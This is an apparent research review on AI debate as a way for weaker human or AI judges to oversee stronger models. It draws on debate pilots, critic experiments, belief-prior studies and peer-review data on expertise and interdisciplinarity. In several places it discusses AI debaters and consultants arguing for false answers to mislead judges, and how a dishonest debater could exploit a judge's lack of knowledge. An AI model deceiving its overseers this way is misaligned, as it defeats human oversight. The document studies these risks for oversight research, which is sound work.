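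In each of two small pilots, five judges completed ten debates and ten consultancies on four questions. They judged 8 of the 10 debates correctly in both pilots, and got all 10 consultancies right in the first pilot and 9 in the second. The combined gap, 16 of 20 debates against 19 of 20 consultancies, would arise by chance about a third of the time even if every judgment were independent. The researchers did not regard the gap as evidence against debate. They thought the high consultancy scores showed that the models were too poor at lying for the test to be valid. GPT-4-Turbo made vague arguments, and Claude 3 Opus refused to mislead the judge or changed sides.

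The pilots still show how people judge a subject they do not know. Some judges worked through the code line by line until they understood it. Others relied on signs that need no programming knowledge. One judge rejected a consultant who said that 14 is less than 5, and another was suspicious of a consultant who kept calling the code's meaning "metaphorical". A third trusted a consultant for giving the same evidence however the question was phrased, which a competent liar could easily do. Correct debaters also contradicted themselves at times, so consistency was an unreliable guide.

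The search engine hardly helped. Judges averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 searches per session, and several searched for the name of a single variable, which means nothing outside the function that uses it. They knew too little about programming to tell what to look up. This worried the researchers, because a dishonest debater could in principle invent its own consistent rules for Python. An economist looking up the survival of mosquito eggs might have similar trouble, although a judge could ask both debaters what to search for.

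### Checking a critique or taking it as testimony

Elasky and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation of why debate helps some weak judges and not others. They paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the problem and a proposed answer, then decided whether the answer was correct. In debate, a critic also stated whether it agreed with the answer and why. They compared this with open consultancy, which had no critic.

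The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance at identifying right answers and at identifying wrong ones. Michael objected, in a comment on an online post about the work, that this measure favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly split, even one who is guessing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) responded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* with plain accuracy figures, which showed smaller gains for the same pairings. The table gives both sets of figures in percentage points. Its last column shows the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking.

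| Debater and judge | Task | Problems | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy | Judge checked: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 976 | +14.0 | +7.6 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 120 | +14.0 | +10.8 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 119 | +15.7 | +10.9 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 975 | +1.4 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
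| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 988 | −0.2 (not significant) | +0.6 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. Elasky and Nakasako found no meaningful benefit in an earlier experiment, in February 2026, that used smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini as debater and GPT-5-nano as judge.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and when the judge checks the critic's statement instead of summarising it. Both conditions held for the three pairings that gained from debate and failed for the two that did not.

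Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem that asked for a tree, a branching diagram of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposed program rejected *s* only if it was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. With three points, for example, the whole tree has size 3 and the two end points have size 1 each, so the smallest total is 5 and a total of 3 is impossible. The judge worked this out itself, saw that the program would accept 3, and changed its verdict.

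In the other case, a program gave correct results except when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge drew up a table of checks, but the entry for zero relied on a special rule that was not in the program. The judge then confidently rejected the critic's objection. A judge can write out checks without having the skill to do them correctly.

The evidence that checking matters is weaker than it appears in the table. The experiment had only five pairings, and both conditions failed for the same two, so their effects cannot be separated. The researchers scored checking in a sample of the code transcripts, and the figures cover only correct verdicts. Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, as it also would if the judge had simply copied the critic.

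The revised post makes copying look more likely. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. This judge had appeared to check its work in 98% of correct verdicts. Some of the drop is expected, since critics make mistakes on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues wrote that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

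On mathematics problems, which were added later, gpt-oss was 5.0 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Its macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the answer. For this judge, the critic seems to have done little more than offset the harm from one-sided advocacy.

Asking weak judges to reason more for themselves is not a safe remedy either. When Kenton and colleagues had judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy either did not change significantly or fell. They suspected that weak judges were replacing the debaters' good reasoning with their own worse reasoning. Judges from another field often lack the competence to benefit from checking the arguments themselves.

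A judge who lacks the subject knowledge may have to rely on testimony alone, and its value depends on whether the speaker would have said the same thing regardless of the truth. Suppose a premise is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A critic that is free to agree might object to 80% of flawed premises and 10% of sound ones. Its objection would raise the probability of a flaw from 0.5 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89, even for a judge who understood none of it. An opponent assigned to attack the premise would object every time, so the fact that it objected would leave the probability at 0.5.

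The critic in these experiments was free to agree, unlike an opponent in ordinary debate, who always has a reason to object, so a judge could do well just by copying the critic. Michael made a related criticism, that the set-up sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and that oversight researchers need to test the adversarial version. The results are therefore better evidence for consulting an honest second expert than for choosing between two rivals.

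### A judge who knows one premise and not the others

Every premise was unfamiliar to these judges, so the experiments cannot show whether a judge would give unfamiliar premises less weight than familiar ones. They do suggest that a judge would assess some premises better than others within a single debate.

Average accuracy could hide differences in how well a judge settles disputes inside and outside their field. Suppose each verdict turns on one of three premises, chosen at random, and only one of the three is in the judge's field. If the judge settles 85% of disputes about that premise correctly and guesses on the other two, overall accuracy is (0.85 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.62. Researchers who saw only that figure might conclude that debate gives a modest benefit, when it gives a large benefit on one premise and none on the other two.

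*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers some indirect support for such a split. In conversations with AI models, people with low confidence in their answers were as easily persuaded of falsehoods as of truths. People who were already confident in the truth were harder to mislead. An entomologist might therefore resist a false claim about mosquitoes but accept a false one about the value of lost work. However, confidence does not reliably indicate expertise, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

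A judge does not need to settle every unfamiliar premise. Michael and colleagues noticed that judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round. They suggested that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. If both debaters accept that dengue falls where *Wolbachia* persists, the economist judging the debate can reasonably accept it too. This works only if debaters concede true premises, but a debater who gains by creating doubt may contest them all.

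When a premise remains in dispute, much depends on whether the opponent can turn an objection into something the judge can check. Judging the tree problem took no great skill once the critic had supplied a small example. In the mosquito debate, an opponent could use arithmetic to show the economist that the programme would lose money if protection ended early, but not to show whether Rio's larvicide would have the same effect in another city.

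*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes two ways a human check can fail. The check itself may let a false claim through, or the person may carry it out incorrectly. Both failures are likely to be more common outside the judge's field, so a single estimate of each judge's error rates would be misleading. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on debate. For questions that span fields, developers would have to run that test separately for each field, because an economist who passes on questions about costs might fail on questions about mosquitoes.

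## Debates judged by people who already hold a view

Experts bring opinions as well as knowledge to a debate. The entomologist judging the mosquito question may have decided years ago whether *Wolbachia* lasts, and may have a vaguer opinion of cost-benefit analysis. Two experiments that recorded judges' answers before and after a debate show how often debate corrects judges who start out wrong and misleads those who start out right.

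### COVID-19 claims before believers and sceptics

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played both debaters and also served as the consultant. The debaters could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation, and the judge could question them in each of three rounds.

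Judges were right in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but the 4.7-point lead is not statistically significant, and neither is the difference between the groups (*p* = 0.13). Debate improved the two groups' accuracy almost equally, by 6.9 and 7.0 points. The leads differ because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.0. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up in 46 of 76 sessions and sceptics in 25 of 64, perhaps because sceptics are slower to believe a lone authority.

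Another weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the debates had more practised and probably better judges. All the judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The gain of about seven points from before to after debate does not depend on that comparison, though less careful judges might gain less.

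A judge's general outlook also poorly predicted whether they were mistaken about a particular claim. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. Someone can be wrong about vaccines and still know how long droplets stay in the air. The researchers also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

### Judges sorted by a belief that bears on the question

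Carro and colleagues linked the general belief more closely to the specific question. They chose ten topics that few laypeople know well, including supersonic aircraft, planets outside the solar system and mirror-image biological molecules. For each topic, they wrote two opposing general statements and ten pairs of specific ones.

A judge might first be asked whether people have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers called judges who said yes "grounded" and those who said no "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. The judge then chose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In one, the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. In the other, it paid for research and concluded that such flights were not viable. The second account is false, but it fits the mistaken belief that no such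 aircraft have been built. Each judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Across the human experiments, judges' first choices matched their general beliefs 67% of the time.

Accuracy across the 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Among erroneous judges it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing, and among grounded judges it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither group's increase was statistically significant on its own.

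Judges who dropped a false belief and started guessing would also improve on the initial accuracy of 41.3%, so the average does not show that they learned anything true. The individual changes of mind are better evidence. Of the 54 judges who started out wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. If those 38 had been guessing, about 19 would have switched. The 80 judges in consultancy looked much more like guessers, since 16 of the 39 who started out wrong changed their answers, as did 18 of the 41 who started out right.

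The published figures from both experiments allow the same calculation for each group of judges.

| Judges | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Right answers abandoned: consultancy | Right answers abandoned: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 42% | 43% | 36% | 13% |
| COVID-19, sceptical | 49% | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| Unfamiliar science, grounded | 53% | 33% | 38% | 7% |
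| Unfamiliar science, erroneous | 30% | 36% | 58% | 22% |

Judges in every group abandoned fewer right answers after debate than after consultancy, but debate did not correct more wrong answers overall. Its advantage seems to come from protecting judges who were already right, because a false argument in a debate always gets a reply. Some of these groups are very small (only nine erroneous judges began the debate with the right answer), and the comparison again favours debate because consultants had a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer.

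The table also shows why erroneous judges gained 24 points and grounded judges only 9. Debate corrected about a third of the wrong answers in each group, and the erroneous judges started with twice as many. A false general belief led judges to the wrong answer more often, but there is no sign that it made wrong answers harder to correct.

### Confidence, and whether a correction spreads

In the COVID-19 debates, confident judges were harder to correct. Judges who started out wrong reached the right answer 61.5% of the time if their initial confidence was below 40 out of 100, 50.0% if it was between 40 and 70, and 33.3% if it was above 70. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more from debate than confident ones, but the difference was not significant.

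In Carro and colleagues' experiments, confidence after a debate was a useful sign of accuracy. Of the people who read a debate, 61.3% chose the right answer, compared with 75.0% of the quarter or so who rated their confidence at 85 or more afterward. After consultancy, by contrast, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly.

The COVID-19 researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, from slightly worse than always answering 50% to slightly better. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

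Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction spreads to related questions. Another 89 judges read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about a different one. For example, a judge who learned from the debate on American policy that Concorde carried paying passengers could infer that an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight, not a test flight. To make such inferences possible, the researchers told each debater to argue consistently with either the true or the false general statement.

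These judges scored 58.4%, about the same as judges who answered the question they had just seen debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit transfers. The evidence is weak because the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, and because the judges' earlier score of 50.6% was on a different question. If the effect is real, a single argument might change a judge's view of several premises from an unfamiliar field, correcting it if the argument is good or distorting it if the argument is misleading.

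### AI judges playing believers and sceptics

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges, which they instructed to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate tended to move Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it held the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it held the false one. Those shifts could be due to chance, but the transfer test produced larger ones in the same directions. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell when it held the false belief, from 16.7% to 5.6%, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

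People in the same study became more accurate whichever belief they started with. This contrast may not be good evidence of how AI models revise beliefs, because the models were instructed to answer from an assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model handled these conflicting instructions. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was just short of statistical significance.

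In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, GPT-4o judged debates using personas based on the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs. It was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew its persona, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But the persona did not make GPT-4o a better substitute for the human judges. After debates, it agreed with them 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one.

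### Trust in the AI as a prior belief

A judge may also have a prior belief about the speaker. *Confirmation bias* examines what happens when people expect an AI system to be right. The term refers to the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes.

The researchers first reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues that involved no debate. In it, people who chatted with a model answered questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The published version of *Confirmation bias* suggests that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. However, hard questions could also explain the pattern, since they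 could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The researchers found no such pattern on reading-comprehension questions.

An invented example shows how this strategy can look like good oversight. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. A person knows 30 of the answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong. Working alone and guessing the rest, the person would have an expected score of 65. If the person instead answers those 30 and copies the model on the other 70, of which it gets 50 right, they score 80 together. This beats both individual scores, even though the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. If the model improves enough to get those 10 questions right too, it scores 80 alone, and the person no longer raises the score.

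An entomologist could score well on questions that span several fields in the same way, by using their own knowledge to settle disputes about mosquitoes and siding with the more confident debater on everything else.

In the first of two new experiments, 192 people discussed questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with GPT-3.5. They were unlikely to know more about these subjects than the model, which had answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. The participants ended up with 71% right, so they would have done better to copy the model's original answers. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, which is close to a one-round debate. This group moved less towards the model's answer and was more accurate when the model was wrong, but its overall accuracy did not improve significantly more than the other group's. The researchers found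 no significant sign that the arguments helped people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, so the arguments may just have made people warier of the model.

In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time. On average, the research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group whose members earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. People who use evidence well can still be misled on a single question, but over many questions they should become less confident in false answers.

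The research helped somewhat, since people moved more strongly towards GPT-4's right answers than its wrong ones. Seeing the answer first may not have caused the problem. A separate group of ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers scored 73%, about the same as the others, so some online sources may have been misleading in themselves. Two of those ten did better than all 106 people who had seen the answers, but the group was small and not randomly assigned.

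### How a single-field expert differs from these judges

Differences in prior beliefs can look like uneven discounting if researchers measure only the final credence. Suppose an entomologist starts with a credence of 0.7 in a premise and an economist starts with 0.3, and both give an argument the same weight, adding 1.25 to their log-odds. The entomologist ends at 0.89 and the economist at 0.60. Neither has discounted the argument, but a study that measured credence only after the debate would find a large gap.

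In the COVID-19 study, debate shifted confidence towards the truth by an average of 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptics. By that measure, the two groups gave the arguments similar weight. But the researchers did not sort the claims by which outlook they favoured. Sceptics might have discounted arguments against their views and accepted arguments for them too easily, and the two errors could have cancelled out in the average.

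Unlike a layperson with an opinion, an expert can judge new arguments about a premise in their field. A vaccine sceptic may be as confident as an immunologist, for example, but the immunologist can better tell whether a new argument about vaccines is good. Experts should therefore hold on to right answers at least as well as the judges in the table. Their behaviour is harder to predict when they are wrong, because they can follow a correction that a layperson would miss but also know enough to explain it away.

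An expert judging premises outside their field is closer to the judges in Carro and colleagues' study, who knew little and were only moderately confident. The similarity is weaker if experts carry confidence from their own field into others. An expert could also object to the answer key, because the researchers wrote the statements and did not have specialists verify them. One of the "true" general statements is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A tissue engineer might reject that statement for good reasons and be classed as wrong.

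None of the claims in these experiments combined premises from different fields. *Confirmation bias* came closest to comparing judges inside and outside their fields, because its freelancers all answered both legal and surgical questions, and a few had worked or trained in law or medicine. Neither kind of experience predicted better answers, but the analysis tested only for a benefit across all subjects combined. Comparing the law and medicine groups on each subject would be a small version of the crossed experiment, though without a debate and with only ten people from law and sixteen from medicine.

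Confirmation bias can also arise when a question has several premises, because judges may form a view of the whole answer as soon as they have settled the part they understand. Suppose the mosquito programme is worthwhile only if every premise holds. An entomologist who decides that *Wolbachia* will die out can correctly answer no, whatever the costs. One who decides that it will last may expect the answer to be yes and so judge the economic case, which is outside their field, too leniently, even though the verdict now depends on it. Researchers could test for this by presenting the premise in the judges' own field first to half of them and last to the rest.

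## What peer review shows about distance between reviewer and work

In peer review, researchers recommend whether to publish other researchers' manuscripts or fund their grant proposals. Journals and funding bodies routinely ask specialists to judge work partly outside their own field. The resulting records cover far more specialists than any debate experiment. They involve no debaters, but they can show whether experts become stricter or more lenient when the work is further from their expertise.

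### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

The most direct evidence comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues designed a research competition with the grant administrators of an American medical school. The school received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine (hormone) diseases and recruited 142 of its own researchers to evaluate them. About a third of the evaluators had published on these diseases, a third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the subject.

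Each evaluator scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients, care or research, which produced 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or how anyone else had scored it.

Each proposal went to about 14 randomly assigned evaluators at varying distances from its subject. Normally an editor or official picks reviewers for their knowledge, so the work that reaches distant reviewers may differ from the work that reaches close ones. With this design, the researchers could separate the effect of distance from the quality of the proposal and the general strictness of the evaluator, much as the crossed design does for a judge's field and a premise's field.

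The researchers measured distance using Medical Subject Headings, a list of 26,579 terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. A trained librarian gave each proposal about 12 of these terms, and the evaluators' publications already had theirs. The researchers treated the proposal's terms and the evaluator's terms as two vectors and measured the angle between them, which was small if the evaluator had often published under the proposal's headings. They ranked all the evaluator-proposal pairs from closest to most distant.

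Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Those who had never published on endocrine disease scored proposals 0.37 points higher than those who had. On the finer measure of distance, scores rose steadily by 1.10 points from the closest pairing of evaluator and proposal to the most distant, or by 0.86 points after adjusting for each evaluator's general strictness.

After the same adjustments, scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so 0.86 points is about half a standard deviation. As a rough illustration, if scores follow a normal curve and an evaluator would pass half of the proposals closest to their own work, they would pass about 69% of equally good proposals at the greatest distance.

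### Noise, private interest or unseen faults

Boudreau and colleagues found that distant evaluators gave higher scores than close ones, and that their scores were no more scattered. Noise, one of the three explanations they considered, does not fit these results. If distant evaluators guessed more because they knew less, their scores would be more scattered but no higher on average, and evaluators who disliked uncertainty would give distant proposals lower scores.

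Another possible explanation is that evaluators mark down rivals who compete with them for money and attention. The researchers expected rivalry to matter most for proposals very close to an evaluator's own work, especially highly novel ones, and perhaps to vary with seniority. They found none of these patterns.

This test is less convincing than the test for noise. Rivalry that fades gradually with distance would also produce a steady slope. The comparison of senior and junior evaluators used only 689 of the scores, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to +1.0 points, wide enough to include a difference as large as the main effect. However, the applicants had published only about a tenth as much as the evaluators, so few of them can have been serious rivals.

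The researchers favoured a third explanation, that specialists see more faults. Any scientist can often see a proposal's merits, but only someone who knows the subject is likely to notice that a method will not work or that a step is missing. This would explain both the direction of the effect and its steady slope.

The researchers also looked for signs that the specialists were right to score more harshly. Ranking the proposals by the closest evaluator's score, instead of the average of all evaluators' scores, moved each proposal by an average of 31.8 places, compared with about 50 for two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals. Some of that movement must come from relying on one person's opinion. But when the researchers removed individual quirks from the specialists' scores, the two rankings of the better proposals differed even more, which suggests that the specialists were responding to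 real differences.

That evidence is indirect, because nobody counted the faults that evaluators noticed, and nobody knew which proposals deserved the money. Specialists who saw the same faults as everyone else but applied a higher standard would produce a similar pattern of scores. In signal detection terms, the experiment found a shift in leaning but could not measure discernment.

If experts distrusted other fields, one would expect the opposite shift. An entomologist judging the mosquito question this way would be hard on the claim that *Wolbachia* persists and easy on the economist's valuation of illness. This is still uneven discounting, but it gives the out-of-field premise too much credence relative to the in-field one. The outsider is too lenient if specialists are right to be severe, but may be closer to the truth if specialists fuss over minor faults.

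### Reviewers who know an area better and favour it

Other evidence suggests that experts favor work in their own area. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied grant committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Reviewers knew more about projects in their own area but were also more biased toward them. Their knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them.

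An earlier draft, Li's *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), explains how to tell bias from knowledge. Suppose a committee could get value *U* by spending the money elsewhere. An impartial reviewer recommends an application if its expected quality exceeds *U*. A reviewer who gains *B* from seeing their own area funded recommends an application in that area if its expected quality exceeds *U* − *B*. This bias lowers the bar for good and bad applications alike, whereas knowledge helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones.

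Li's draft covers almost 100,000 applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists attract more citations, so a simple comparison could not separate closeness from quality. To separate them, Li compared applicants cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

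Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%. Li measured the quality of applications, including unfunded ones, by tracking publications that matched them. This was possible because researchers often apply with nearly finished work. Ignoring these relationships would have removed both the reviewers' bias and their knowledge, and lowered the quality of the funded research by 2 to 3%.

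Reviewers for the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, showed a similar mixture. In *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024) analysed 16,636 evaluations of proposals to the foundation. They used a language model to compare the text of each proposal with the reviewer's publications, and classed the closest quarter of pairings as expert. For example, an endocrinologist counted as an expert on treating people at risk of diabetes but not on the brain activity of neurological patients.

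Franzoni and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for funded proposals with what the research later achieved. On a five-band scale, projects that an expert scored one band worse produced 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Non-experts' scores did not significantly predict either. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions, but their predictions were no better, so general scientific distinction did not make up for unfamiliarity with the subject.

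The experts' low scores were usually right, but their high scores were often far too optimistic. On average, they also scored proposals slightly more favourably than non-experts did, the opposite of what Boudreau and colleagues found.

The NIH and Novo Nordisk criteria both included the applicant's qualifications, so reviewers could favour people as well as ideas. Li also measured reviewers' closeness to the applicant, not to the content of the proposal. The medical school's competition hid the applicants' names, and the study of it measured only reviewers' closeness to the subject matter. A debate judge has no colleague to favour, so the blind competition is a better guide to how a judge would lean. But an expert might still favour a premise because it makes their own field look important.

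The evidence on discernment is more consistent. Both Li and Franzoni and colleagues found that reviewers who knew an area were better at telling good work from bad. Franzoni and colleagues describe how this might happen when an applicant claims to use the best available method. A reviewer who does not know the method has to take this at face value. One who knows the method but not the field can tell whether it would work, but not whether other researchers have something better, so questioning the claim properly takes knowledge of both.

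This result has two weaknesses. Officials chose the reviewers partly for their expertise, so experts may have received more conventional projects, whose results are easier to predict. Outcomes were also available only for funded projects, and the researchers' statistical correction for this is valid only if a reviewer's workload affects which projects are funded but not how well they turn out.

*Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* (Franzoni, 2025) is the registered plan for a randomised trial designed to remove the problem of assignment. Biomedical researchers would be assigned at random to a project close to their work or one further from it. They would predict its publications, citations and other results, making at least 490 predictions in total, and the trial would compare the two groups' errors. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal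 impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, expected the trial to run until mid-March 2026. Even the more distant reviewers work in the same broad field, so the trial concerns familiarity with a topic more than the gap between disciplines.

### Proposals and papers that mix fields

Many researchers believe that reviewers mark down work that crosses fields. In *Not real or too soft?* (Hyrynsalmi, Liebel and colleagues, 2025), at least 27 of 73 software engineering researchers reported negative feedback on their interdisciplinary work. People with such experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey.

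*How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* (Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues, 2012) summarises early attempts to measure the penalty for interdisciplinary work, which gave mixed results. Reviews of 38 American projects showed a weak link between combining fields and low grades, while an assessment of 185 Dutch physics programmes showed no bias.

*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) provides much stronger evidence of a penalty. It examined all 18,476 proposals to an Australian national grant scheme over five years. Applicants had to choose their fields from a list of 1,238 and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. The researchers turned these percentages into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mixture of very different fields. They adapted the score from a measure of biodiversity,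 so a project by biologists and artists would count as more mixed than one by biochemists and geneticists.

In the fitted line, the chance of funding fell from about 20.5% at a score of 0 to 14.7% at a score of 1. The pattern appeared in almost every field and persisted after adjusting for year, type of institution and number of investigators.

The researchers suggested that reviewers may be unable to assess every part of a mixed proposal. They also suggested that mixed proposals may be worse on average, since collaborators have to spend time developing a common language. They had no measure of quality and did not analyse who reviewed each proposal, so their result does not show that any reviewer distrusted material from another field.

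Reviewers who understand their own part of a proposal perfectly well may also mark it down. *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?* (Bammer, 2016) describes a study of whether doctors should prescribe heroin to people dependent on it. The study needed an estimate of the number of users, an ethical assessment and an analysis of the illicit market. Most of these parts would have looked routine to specialists, although they were essential to the study. The police also feared that prescriptions would attract users from elsewhere, a question outside all the disciplines involved.

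A funding reviewer may give a study a lower score because its demography is uninteresting. A debate judge only has to decide whether the demography is correct, so this part of the penalty should not apply to debate.

Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, found that the effect of mixing fields depends on what the researcher mixes. They analysed 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, that authors had submitted to 62 journals, mainly in the physical sciences. They measured the mixture of fields in each manuscript's title and abstract separately from the mixture in its references, using the index

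*I* = 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of field *i*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between fields *i* and *j*, and the sum runs over every pair, including each field with itself. A paper entirely in physics scores 0. If a paper is half physics and half biology, and their similarity is 0.2, it scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.4.

Manuscripts whose topics were one standard deviation more mixed were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while those whose references were one standard deviation more mixed were 0.9 points more likely to be accepted. Both effects are small, given that the journals accepted roughly half of the manuscripts in the sample. The penalty for a mixed topic disappeared when the references were also highly mixed. Journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary favoured both kinds of mixing.

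Xiang and colleagues suggest that a wide range of references may reflect better tools and evidence. It may also reassure reviewers from different disciplines, who expect to see work from their own fields cited. Authors can easily add references, so this reassurance is weak evidence that the work is sound.

The individual reviews showed a smaller penalty for mixed topics, 0.4 points, so some of the 1.2 points may come from editors' decisions. The researchers could not measure a manuscript's quality directly, so they used its authors' publication records instead. If papers on mixed topics are slightly worse than others, the penalty may be deserved.

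### Why distance, novelty and mixing give different results

These studies seem to conflict only if we treat distance from the reviewer, novelty and the mixing of fields as the same thing. Distance depends on who is reading, novelty on what researchers have published before, and mixing only on the content of the work. For example, a standard cost-effectiveness analysis of a vaccine mixes medicine and economics but is not novel. It is close to a health economist's work and distant from a virologist's.

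| Variable | What happens as it increases |
|---|---|
| Distance from the reviewer | Scores rise by about 0.9 to 1.1 points out of 10 in a blind competition (Boudreau and colleagues). Reviewers who know the applicants or their area favour them (Li), and distant reviewers' scores predict results less well (Franzoni and colleagues). |
| Novelty | Scores fall for the most novel proposals (Boudreau and colleagues). |
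| Mixing of fields | The chance of a grant falls from 20.5% to 14.7% (Bromham and colleagues). The chance of publication falls with mixed topics and rises with mixed references (Xiang and colleagues). |

Boudreau and colleagues could separate distance from novelty because they measured both. They measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's subject headings had never appeared together in about 21 million published articles. In their data, novelty had almost no correlation with distance (0.10), and the two had opposite effects on scores.

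The penalty for novelty is less certain than the effect of distance, because nobody can assign novelty to proposals at random. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel after many adjustments, but only 0.25 points lower without any, a difference that could have been due to chance. Xiang and colleagues also cite other research in which journals evaluated novel papers more favorably.

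Novelty is harder to separate from interdisciplinarity. Xiang and colleagues report that one widely used measure of novelty has a correlation of 0.887 with a measure of interdisciplinarity, because both measure unusual combinations in a paper's references. Some apparent disagreements between studies may therefore come from their choice of measure.

Mixed work can also do badly even if every reviewer is fair or lenient towards the other field. Suppose a proposal must satisfy both an entomologist and an economist, and has a 60% chance with each. If the two judge it by unrelated standards, its chance of satisfying both is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. A purely entomological proposal with a 60% chance with each of two entomologists would have a better chance of satisfying both, somewhere between 36% and 60%, because the two would often agree with each other.

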